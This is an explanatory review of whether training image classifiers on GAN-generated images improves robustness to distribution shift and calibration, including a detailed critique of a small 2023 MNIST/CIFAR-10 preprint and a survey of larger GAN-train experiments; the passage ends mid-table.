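# Training image classifiers on GAN-generated images: effects on robustness to distribution shift and on calibration

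## GANs, distribution shift and calibration: what the question means

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. It learns from correctly labeled examples, which cost money to collect and, in medicine, may be too scarce. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can make more. It is an image generator that trains against a second network, which learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. If the generator also takes a class label as input, each image it makes already has a label, so a classifier can train on it.

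Whether the classifier ends up better depends on what is measured. The usual measure is accuracy on ordinary test images, but a classifier in use will also receive images taken with a different camera, in fog, or in a style absent from its training set. This difference between the training images and later ones is called distribution shift. Users also need to know when to distrust a prediction, so the model's confidence should match how often it is right. This match is called calibration. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time is poorly calibrated, even if 80% is good accuracy for the task.

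Published results are mixed. In *Analyzing Effects of Fake Training Data on the Performance of Deep Learning*, Seth, Bhandari and Lakara (2023) raised a classifier's accuracy on noisy digits from 0.9158 to 0.9596 by using GAN images for one in eight training images. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), as summarised in Borji's *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), trained classifiers on GAN images alone and found them much less accurate on real photographs than classifiers trained on real images. The two experiments used different generators, proportions of GAN images and tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

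### How a GAN learns to produce labelled images

The recipe dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues published *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), the probability that x came from the training data and not from G. Both train on one formula, in opposite directions:

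$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D gives generated images a low probability of being real. Training updates D to raise V and G to lower it. Since G appears only in the second term, it can lower V only by producing images that D rates as real. Each training iteration samples a batch of noise and a batch of real images, takes one or more steps on D, and then takes one step on G. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, which flattens the second term and leaves G with almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had G maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same end point but gives much stronger gradients at the start. Most later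 GANs use this "non-saturating" version.

On paper the scheme works perfectly. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_g is the distribution of generated images. Put that back into the formula and V becomes −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that reaches zero only when they are identical. The optimum is thus a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly, with D stuck at ½ everywhere. But the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and no actual training run meets those conditions.

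A GAN needs only a small change to generate labelled images. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) fed the class label y to both networks, so that D assesses the image together with its label and G has to produce something plausible for that label. They tested this conditional GAN on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, and got digits of the class they requested. Any generator that takes a class as input is called a class-conditional generator. The method doesn't guarantee that an image matches its label, however. G can produce a passable 9 when given the label "4", and a classifier will learn from that mistake as readily as from a correct example.

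### Why rare kinds of image go missing

A mode is a cluster of similar examples within a distribution, such as greyhounds seen from the front among photographs of dogs. GANs often drop modes because of their training objective. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (Li and Malik, 2018) contrasts this objective with maximum likelihood, an older method that multiplies together the densities a model gives to all the training examples. If the model gives almost no density to even one example, the product falls close to zero, so the model has to give some density to every example. The GAN objective contains no such term. Under idealised assumptions, its non-saturating version comes close to minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises implausible images heavily and missing ones only mildly. Li and Malik point out that this derivation requires access to the true data distribution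 during training, which nobody has, so it is better as intuition than as proof.

Once a mode becomes scarce, training does little to bring it back. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) explains that a scarce mode contributes few generated samples to each training batch, so it barely affects the update to G and becomes scarcer still. A mode that G has not yet found has almost no influence on the update.

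Researchers have measured the loss in two different ways. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox. If a generator can make only N distinct images, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate, so squaring the sample size at which near-duplicates appear gives a rough upper limit on N. For two GANs of the time, 400 generated faces were enough, which implies about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the training set. The duplicates did not match their nearest training images, so memorisation did not explain them. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, near-duplicates appeared among 500 generated aeroplanes but among only 50 automobiles or 50 frogs. A sample of 50 implies about 2,500 distinct images, half the number of real training images in each of those classes. The test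 depends on people judging which pairs count as duplicates, and a generator that makes one image far too often would also fail it, but either fault makes the training data less varied.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked instead at the content of the images. They ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, over 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones and compared the totals. A GAN for churches produced too few people, cars and fences. They were surprised that the generator left out difficult objects, rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space with plausible parts of a church. StyleGAN, a stronger model, got beds and curtains about right in bedroom scenes but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

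Newer work has reduced this problem. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that an ordinary discriminator needs only one boundary between real and generated images, so G can succeed by pushing all its output just past that boundary. Their loss has D compare each generated image with a real one. On a test set with 1,000 equally common modes, a small network covered 693 with the ordinary loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss. So adversarial training does not inherently omit modes. However, equally common modes make the test easier, and most of the classifier experiments used GANs that predate this loss.

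The worry is that the images a GAN leaves out are likely to be the unusual ones, which would have helped a classifier most under distribution shift.

### FID and the generators that recur

The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). One passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians from their means μ and covariance matrices C:

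$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. Borji lists its drawbacks: it assumes the features are Gaussian, which they may not be; samples below about 50,000 images inflate the score; and it combines image quality and variety in one number. Ravuri and Vinyals also found that FID did not predict how useful the images were for training a classifier.

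BigGAN shows how FID can mislead by combining image quality and variety in one score. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced this class-conditional ImageNet generator, which cut the best FID at 128×128 pixels from 18.65 to 7.4. It also popularized truncation, which resamples any noise value that falls too far from zero and makes the images cleaner but less varied. Mild truncation improves FID because the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety, and only strong truncation makes FID much worse. Choosing the setting with the best FID may therefore discard variety that a classifier needs.

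The third generator that appears often is StyleGAN2-ADA. When training images are few, the discriminator memorises them and stops giving the generator useful feedback. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) applies flips, rotations and colour changes to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, and applies them more often as signs of memorisation grow. These distortions do not leak into the generator's output as long as they are not too frequent. With this method, a few thousand training images are enough for good results, and the record FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.59 to 2.42. Small classifier studies often use this model because its CIFAR-10 version is free to download.

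In most classifier studies, these GANs are closed-set generators, meaning that they were trained only on the classifier's own training images. Since about 2022, the field has largely moved from GANs to diffusion and flow models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step until an image remains, while a flow model learns a direct path from noise to image. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these two families dominant in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*. Shirvani's history in *Image Generation Models* (2026) also goes from GANs to diffusion and then to flows. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tests thirteen text-to-image diffusion models, and no GANs, as sources of classifier training data.

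GAN evidence is therefore older, and newer results from diffusion models do not automatically apply to GANs. The best-known diffusion models are web-trained generators, which learned from a huge outside collection of images. If Stable Diffusion helps a classifier recognise sketches, this may be because its training data included sketches, while a GAN trained only on the classifier's own photographs had none to learn from. Outside data does not guarantee a benefit, though. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) treats diffusion images as a practical training resource but warns that their artifacts and their distance from real data can hurt generalisation.

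### Replacing real images or adding to them

Researchers can use generated images in a training set in two ways, which published summaries often fail to distinguish. In a replacement design, used by Seth and colleagues, synthetic images replace real ones and the training set stays the same size. In an addition design, synthetic images are added to the full set of real ones. Bansal and Grover (2023) did this in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, adding 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images to the 1.3 million real images in ImageNet.

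When GAN images replace real ones, a bad result may only mean that the classifier had fewer real images to learn from, and when they are added to the real images, a good result may only mean that it trained for longer on a bigger set. Replacement is the stricter test of whether a synthetic image is as useful as a real one, while addition is closer to what a practitioner with a fixed stock of real images would do.

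Papers also state the mixture in different ways. The mixing ratio α is the number of synthetic images per real image, and the synthetic share is the fraction of the whole training set that is synthetic, α/(1+α). An original-to-synthetic ratio of 5:1 is α = 0.2 and a share of 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%, which is easy to mistake for 20%. The order of the numbers can also vary within a paper. Seth and colleagues write this mixture as 5:1 in their results tables and as 1:5 in their discussion. For 60,000 real images, the size of MNIST's training set, the conversions are as follows.

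| Original : synthetic | α | Synthetic share | Replacement design (real + synthetic) | Addition design (real + synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 0.10 | 9.1% | 54,545 + 5,455 | 60,000 + 6,000 |
| 7:1 | 0.14 | 12.5% | 52,500 + 7,500 | 60,000 + 8,571 |
| 5:1 | 0.20 | 16.7% | 50,000 + 10,000 | 60,000 + 12,000 |
| 1:1 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 30,000 + 30,000 | 60,000 + 60,000 |
| 1:2 | 2.00 | 66.7% | 20,000 + 40,000 | 60,000 + 120,000 |

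### Four kinds of test

"Robust to out-of-distribution data" can refer to any of four tests, and success on one says little about the rest.

Common corruptions are the kinds of image damage that a sensor, the weather or a file format might cause, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. MNIST-C applies them to the MNIST test digits, and CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply them to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These tests are popular and easy to run because the correct labels stay the same and researchers can choose the severity. However, the corruptions are synthetic, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold on more realistic shifts.

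Natural shifts test a classifier on real images from a different source than its training data. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. Accuracy can drop sharply under these shifts. Bansal and Grover cite a 50% drop for ResNet-101, a common classifier, between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

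An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, usually too small to see, that an attacker computes from the classifier to force an error. It tests the worst case rather than the typical one that corruptions test, and a classifier that is robust to random noise can still fail on nearly every adversarial image.

The last test gives the classifier an image that belongs to none of its classes, such as a shoe for a digit classifier. No label is correct, so accuracy can't be measured. The test instead measures whether the model's confidence, or some other score, is reliably lower for the shoe than for a digit.

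For natural shifts, raw accuracy has a weakness as a measure of robustness. Better classifiers tend to do better everywhere, so a gain on ImageNet-Sketch may be nothing more than a gain on ImageNet carried over. Effective robustness takes that part out. For a classifier f, an ordinary test set D and a shifted one D′, with A for accuracy, Bansal and Grover write it as

$$\text{ER}(f) = A(f, D') - \beta(A(f, D))$$

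where β is a straight line fitted to standard classifiers, which predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. Suppose the line is β(z) = 0.9z − 0.25. A standard classifier with 75% ordinary accuracy should then get 42.5% on the shifted set, and one that gets 47.5% has an effective robustness of +5 points. Now take a much weaker classifier, with 50% on the ordinary set and 30% on the shifted one. The line predicts 20%, so its effective robustness is +10 points, twice as high, although it is worse on both sets. A paper that reports effective robustness without the two accuracies beside it has left out something the reader needs.

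### Calibration, and why accuracy does not settle it

A classifier computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the highest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on it. Sort the N predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin b, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions n_b in its bin:

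$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right|$$

A hypothetical classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and forty have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the classifier's confidence exceeds its accuracy by an average of seven percentage points.

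ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the forty less confident predictions in the example instead had accuracy 0.775, the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and the ECE with two bins would be 0.06. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.85, so the ECE would be zero. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this dependence on binning a major limitation and add that it makes ECE sensitive to small test sets.

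Two other scores, the Brier score and log loss, need no bins. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over the images. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. If a model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the first is correct, the Brier score for that image is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 and the log loss is 0.36. The Brier score for one image can never exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate its average. Both scores also improve when accuracy improves, so a better Brier score is not by itself evidence of better calibration.

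Conversely, a good ECE does not imply good accuracy. On ten equally common classes, a model that answers "cat" to everything with 10% confidence has a perfect ECE but is no more accurate than random guessing.

Temperature scaling, a correction applied after training, shows that calibration can change while accuracy stays fixed. It divides all the raw scores by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax, using the T that minimises log loss on held-out images. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but dividing by a positive number never changes which score is largest, so every prediction stays the same. Suppose the first example above, with the ECE of 0.07, came from a two-class problem. Setting T = 1.34 lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.90 and the confidence of 0.70 to about 0.65. The ECE falls to 0.02, and the model still gets 78 of the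 100 images right.

A study of GAN images that reports only accuracy therefore provides no evidence about calibration. Some calibration damage is also easy to undo with temperature scaling, so a fair comparison fits a separate temperature to the real-only classifier and to the one trained on generated images before comparing their ECEs. The held-out images used to fit these temperatures usually resemble the training set, so the temperatures may not suit sketches or another hospital's scans. Across 420 models and eight classification tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary test images.

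## A small study that varied the share of GAN images

In a March 2023 preprint, Seth and colleagues trained the same small classifier on different mixtures of real and GAN images. They concluded that a few GAN images make it much more robust to unfamiliar data, but their results give this conclusion little support. The study is worth examining in detail because it contains several mistakes that are easy to repeat.

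### The setup and the clean results

The study used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same format as MNIST, with ten classes and 10,000 test images. The researchers trained a conditional GAN themselves for the digits and clothes, and downloaded the official StyleGAN2-ADA model for CIFAR-10. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which slide filters over an image to detect local patterns. They trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training set) on digits and clothes and for 50 on CIFAR-10. The study used a replacement design, in which GAN images took the place of real ones, and the researchers trained a new network with the same settings for each mixture.

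The table gives their test accuracies on real images, in percent. A dash means that they give no figure.

| Original : synthetic | Synthetic share | MNIST, clean | MNIST, shot noise | Fashion-MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0% | 94.84 | 91.58 | 88.20 | 67.71 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | – | 76.25 | – | – |
| 9:1 | 10.0% | – | 79.33 | – | – |
| 8:1 | 11.1% | – | 89.23 | – | – |
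| 7:1 | 12.5% | – | 95.96 | – | – |
| 6:1 | 14.3% | – | 95.66 | – | – |
| 5:1 | 16.7% | 93.22 | 92.01 | 87.22 | 68.43 |
| 2:1 | 33.3% | 94.27 | 85.72 | 87.31 | 68.40 |
| 1:1 | 50.0% | 94.09 | 82.42 | 86.99 | 67.28 |
| 1:2 | 66.7% | 92.04 | 84.64 | 86.58 | 68.39 |
| GAN only | 100% | 89.84 | 76.57 | 58.39 | 65.23 |

On clean images of digits and clothes, every mixture of real and GAN training images did worse than real images alone. The drops in performance were mostly small and didn't closely follow the share of GAN images. On MNIST, for example, a training set with one GAN image in six did worse than one that was half GAN images.

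On CIFAR-10 the best mixture gained 0.7 points. For an accuracy near 68% on 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.5 points, so this gain could easily be chance. The more interesting result is that training on GAN images alone came within 2.5 points of training on real ones. StyleGAN2-ADA is a far better generator than the home-trained GAN, but it had also learned from the full CIFAR-10 training set. When a GAN image replaced a real one, the classifier could still get some of the real image's information through the generator. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how the classifier would do if the missing real images had never existed.

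### The noisy digits

Seth and colleagues tested robustness on one corruption from MNIST-C, shot noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. The network trained only on real images classified 91.58% of the noisy digits correctly. With 9.1% GAN images, the smallest share they tried, accuracy dropped to 76.25%. This was the worst result in the series, slightly below that of the network trained only on GAN images. Accuracy rose to 95.96% at a share of 12.5% and fell back to 82.42% at 50%.

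If the training set had MNIST's usual 60,000 images, the 20-point rise came from replacing about 2,000 more real digits with GAN digits. It is hard to see why 5,455 GAN digits would ruin a classifier and 7,500 would improve it.

Only three of the nine mixtures beat the real-only network. The nine averaged 86.8%, 4.8 points below the real-only network. The authors cite the 5:1 mixture as an example of a small addition that makes a model significantly more robust, but it gained 0.4 points.

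The limited number of test images cannot explain swings of 15 or 20 points. The standard error of an accuracy p on n images is √(p(1−p)/n), which for 10,000 images is about 0.3 points at 92% and 0.4 points at 76%. Sampling error of this size is enough to make the 5:1 gain meaningless.

The variation most likely comes from the training itself. A network starts from random weights and sees its training images in random order, so two runs of the same procedure produce different networks. Seth and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a reader can't separate the effect of the GAN images from random variation between runs.

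Other researchers have measured how much this luck can affect accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. The best and worst runs differed by 6.6 points after 4 epochs and by 1.4 after 64. Jordan also found that runs differ more on shifted images. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports the same pattern for a method of resisting corruption. Across eight seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% on clean ImageNet images and from 34.2% to 37.6% on corrupted images.

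The small MNIST network in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of SGD* (2019) is a closer match in size. It reached 93 ± 2% accuracy on clean digits over many seeds and samples of the data. A similar spread would cover most of the clean MNIST differences in the table.

Still, none of these spreads comes near 20 points. Seth and colleagues trained their networks briefly at a low learning rate, which may have made them unusually erratic. Something else may also have changed between runs, such as the particular GAN digits in each mixture. Differences between runs remain the best explanation, but nobody has shown that they are large enough.

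Only more training runs can show whether the training recipe matters; more test images would not solve this. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, which is a proof that no pixel change below a given size can alter the network's answer. MNIST networks that came out well by luck also did well on a second test set, with correlations of at least 96.6%, so one network can be truly more robust than another trained with the same recipe.

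### Was the best network more robust?

The network trained with a 12.5% share of GAN images scored 95.96% on noisy digits, higher than the real-only network's 94.84% on clean digits. Noise normally makes digits harder to classify, so the network trained with GAN images was probably more accurate in general, with a clean accuracy of 96% or more. Effective robustness would adjust for this, but calculating it requires the network's clean accuracy, which Seth and colleagues don't report for any share between 9.1% and 14.3%.

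The 5:1 mixture has figures for both clean and noisy digits, and they are the best evidence for the authors' view. The real-only network scored 3.3 points lower on noisy digits than on clean ones, while the 5:1 network scored only 1.2 points lower. However, about four fifths of that improvement comes from the 5:1 network doing worse on clean digits. At 2:1 and 1:1, the drop grew to 8.6 and 11.7 points.

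Shot noise was also a poor choice for the study's only corruption, because it left less room for improvement than other corruptions would have. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested a plain convolutional network, trained only on clean real digits, on all fifteen corruptions in the benchmark. Shot noise hurt it the least, lowering its accuracy from 99.22% to 98.26%, which is still better than all eleven networks in the table. The network got only 56.33% of digits right when they were shifted sideways or up and down, and 67.17% when only their outlines remained.

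A good score on shot noise is also a poor guide to scores on the other corruptions. Mu and Gilmer tested a network trained against adversarial perturbations. It scored 98.16% on shot noise, about the same as the plain network, but 10.36% on brightened digits, where the plain network scored 97.32%.

Seth and colleagues argue that even a few GAN images make the classifier more robust because the images come from random noise and have no definite distribution. But the images do have a definite distribution, the p_g in the formulas above, because a trained generator turns a known distribution of noise into one particular distribution of images. A more plausible explanation is that imperfect GAN digits have speckled or blurry strokes and so act like slightly noisy training examples. If so, adding noise to real digits might have the same effect without a GAN.

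### Where the "700%" comes from

The preprint claims that mixed training improves accuracy on out-of-distribution images by "the order of 700%" in certain cases. Only the Fashion-MNIST figures fit this claim, and the test images there are images of clothes generated by the GAN itself. The real-only classifier got 9.79% of them right, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes, while the 5:1 classifier got 87.15%, a relative increase of 790%. On the noisy digits, the largest relative gain over the real-only network was 4.8%.

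But the 5:1 classifier had trained on clothes from that same GAN and the real-only classifier had not, so the comparison doesn't show how either would cope with a new kind of image. Seth and colleagues partly concede this in their analysis, writing that the improvement may simply reflect the model's knowledge of the synthetic distribution, but they still count it as robustness in their results.

The same comparison on the other datasets gives much smaller gains. Accuracy rose from 23.65% to 95.28% on GAN digits, and from 63.36% to 73.63% on StyleGAN2-ADA's images, a relative increase of 16%. The best generator gave the smallest gain. This makes sense if the test mainly measures how odd a GAN's images look to a classifier that has never seen them. A classifier can learn those oddities instead of the objects. *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (Wimmer,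 Söllinger and Uhl, 2024) describes the traces that generators leave in their images as a fingerprint that real images lack, and examines its effect on classifiers trained with images from a GAN and from a diffusion model.

The real-only classifier's 9.79% accuracy on the GAN's images of clothes is suspicious because it is no better than guessing. The GAN's labels must have been broadly correct, since a classifier trained only on its images got 58.39% of real clothes right. One possible explanation is that the real and GAN files were prepared differently, for example with pixel values on different scales, but the preprint doesn't give enough detail to check.

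### Claims that the experiment did not test

In the abstract, Seth and colleagues also promise results on "the general quality of predictions", and in the introduction they state that a few synthetic images help with class imbalance, where some classes have far fewer examples than others. Their experiment does not test the claim about imbalance, because Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have equal numbers of images in each class, MNIST nearly does, and they did not remove images from any class to create a shortage. They did not test calibration either, since their only measure of prediction quality is accuracy.

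### Similar experiments with repeated runs

In *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones*, Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018) ran almost the same experiment as Seth and colleagues, five years earlier. Seth and colleagues believed that nobody had yet combined real and synthetic images in one classification dataset and varied the ratio. The 2018 team also used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and kept the training set at a constant size, varying the synthetic share from 0% to 100% in steps of 12.5 points. They tested six kinds of generator, four of them GANs, and trained each with eight seeds.

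Some mixtures with a low synthetic share slightly beat real data on clean images, but none with a high share did. Results varied widely between seeds. When the classifier trained only on clothing images from the standard GAN, the best seed reached 84.43% accuracy but the average was 67.75%, because some of the GANs failed to train properly. To find out whether the GANs or the classifiers caused this spread, Lesort and colleagues switched to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and involves no randomness. The spread stayed about the same, so it came from the GANs.

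If Seth and colleagues used one GAN for all their digit mixtures, as their description suggests, a bad GAN can't explain why the results varied so much with the share of GAN images. But it could have lowered all the digit results, and it might explain why their GAN-only result on clothes was so poor.

More recent experiments with repeated runs show much steadier results, although none of them used a GAN. In *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025) replaced CIFAR-10 photographs with Stable Diffusion images in steps of ten percentage points and repeated each experiment ten times. Each increase in the share of real images improved accuracy. Their small convolutional network scored 64.13% with only real images and 14.30% with only synthetic images, a far bigger gap than with StyleGAN2-ADA. Stable Diffusion was trained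 on web data, so the loss may differ in size for closed-set GANs. Steps of ten points could also miss a narrow peak at 12.5%.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four modern generators on MNIST and added their images to the real ones. With one synthetic image for every five real ones, accuracy averaged over three seeds changed by at most 0.14 points for any of four classifiers. Adding synthetic images to the real ones is gentler than replacing them. Even so, all their classifiers trained only on real images scored at least 99%, compared with 94.84% for Seth and colleagues, and properly trained classifiers leave little room for GAN digits to improve accuracy on clean MNIST.

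### What a repeat would need

The preprint is still in its first version, and no one appears to have replicated the study. A replication would take little compute, since networks for MNIST train in minutes.

The repeat would have to train several GANs, and several classifiers on the images of each, because one bad GAN would affect every classifier trained on its images. Smaller effects need more runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each share gets n independent runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is s√(2/n). With s at 2 points and ten runs per share, that is 0.9 points, which is small enough to check the gain of 4.4 points at a share of 12.5%. Checking the gain of 0.4 points at 5:1 would take well over a hundred runs per share. The classifiers should also train until they reach about 99% on clean digits. *Stylized Synthetic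 Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) puts real and generated images into every batch in a fixed proportion to stabilise training, which would help here too.

Each classifier should then be tested on all fifteen MNIST-C corruptions, with its clean accuracy reported next to the results. Saving the predicted probabilities takes no extra work and would allow the ECE and the Brier score to be computed on clean and corrupted digits, before and after temperature scaling.

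The comparison also needs two more controls. A classifier trained only on the remaining real images would show how much of any change comes from losing real data. A second classifier should be trained with noisy copies of real digits in place of the missing images. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) offers a design to follow, with ten runs on CIFAR-10 at each noise level. The added noise should be of a kind that MNIST-C doesn't contain. Mu and Gilmer raised accuracy on shot noise to 99.14% by training on shot noise, and they warn that the benchmark is no longer a meaningful test when a model trains on the corruptions it contains.

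Finally, the researchers should use separate validation images to choose the share of GAN images before they look at the test results. Picking the best of nine erratic scores makes almost any method look good. If GAN digits help at a share of 12.5%, they should also help a little at nearby shares, and they certainly shouldn't lower the score by 15 points at 9.1%.

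## Large experiments that replace or add training images

The accuracies in Seth and colleagues' study varied too much to show whether GAN images help. Other researchers have run similar experiments with larger datasets, better-trained classifiers and, in some cases, millions of generated images. They mostly tested on ordinary images from the same source as the training set, so the results are only indirect evidence about distribution shift and no evidence about calibration. These experiments measure how much of what a classifier needs to learn is present in a generator's images.

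### GAN-train and GAN-test

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, proposed two accuracy measures for judging a class-conditional GAN. GAN-train is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated images. GAN-test is the accuracy on generated images of a classifier trained on real images.

Suppose a GAN draws one perfect greyhound again and again. Its GAN-test score will be high, because a classifier that has learned from real dogs recognises the greyhound every time. Its GAN-train score will be low, because a classifier that has seen only this greyhound knows little about other dogs. Poor images and wrong labels lower both scores, so a GAN-train score far below the GAN-test score points to missing variety. (Seth and colleagues' 9.79% on GAN clothes was a GAN-test score, though they didn't call it that.)

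To check GAN-train and GAN-test, Shmelkov and colleagues damaged real CIFAR-10 images and treated them as a generator's output. Black and white specks on up to 20% of the pixels barely changed GAN-train but cut GAN-test from 82% to 15%. In a second check, they added mild noise to the full training set and to a random 5,000 of its images. GAN-test was 95% in both cases, while GAN-train fell from 91% to 80% with the smaller set. FID rose only from 27.1 to 29.6, even though the smaller set had a tenth of the images.

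The strongest GAN tested was SNGAN, a class-conditional model from 2018. The table shows its results as percentages. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. The ImageNet images were 128 pixels wide.

| Dataset | Trained and tested on real images | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 82.2 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 45.0 | 59.4 |
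| ImageNet | 59.1 | 9.3 | 39.5 |

On MNIST, GAN digits were nearly as good as real ones, so the accuracy of only 89.84% that Seth and colleagues got from GAN digits alone was probably due to their GAN or their training. On ImageNet, GAN-test accuracy was four times GAN-train accuracy, which suggests that many of the images were recognisable but too alike, so generating more would not necessarily have helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped rising after about 15,000 to 20,000 SNGAN images, and on CIFAR-100 after about 25,000.

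### BigGAN in place of ImageNet

BigGAN's images were far more convincing than SNGAN's, and its FID suggested that it was close to the real distribution. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested this with a GAN-train experiment on ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer classifier) for 90 epochs, and evaluated it on real photographs.

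At 256 pixels, the classifier trained on real images had a top-1 accuracy of 73.09%, the share of images for which its first guess was correct. Training on images from BigGAN-deep instead reduced this to 42.65%. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones, fell from 91.47% to 65.92%. The paper's abstract swaps the two drops, giving 27.9% for top-1 and 41.6% for top-5. Both figures are relative to the original accuracy. Top-1 accuracy fell by 30.4 percentage points, which is 41.6% of its original value.

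VQ-VAE-2, which is not a GAN, produced better training images than BigGAN-deep. It compresses images into grids of codes and uses a method related to maximum likelihood to learn which codes tend to occur together. A classifier trained on its images reached a top-1 accuracy of 54.83%, although its FID of 38.05 was much worse than BigGAN-deep's 11.78. One would expect this from Li and Malik's account of the two training objectives, since maximum likelihood penalises a model heavily for leaving out parts of the training data.

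The loss in accuracy was very uneven across classes, which the average doesn't show. The BigGAN-trained classifier averaged about 43% accuracy but got every real test image wrong for balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. For six classes, including red fox, squirrel monkey and strawberry, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on photographs. Training on VQ-VAE-2 images left no class at 0% and gave higher accuracy than training on BigGAN-deep images for 87.6% of the classes.

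Ravuri and Vinyals acknowledge that the accuracies they report would not reflect a loss of confidence. A classifier trained on poor images might give the right class a probability of only 0.51 on an image whose class is certain, and its prediction would still count as correct. The Brier score would reflect the lower confidence, but they found little practical benefit in using it.

### Why FID did not pick the most useful images

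Ravuri and Vinyals also tried different truncation settings for BigGAN-deep (lower settings produce cleaner but less varied images) and trained a new classifier on images from each. Some of the results are below.

| Truncation setting | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
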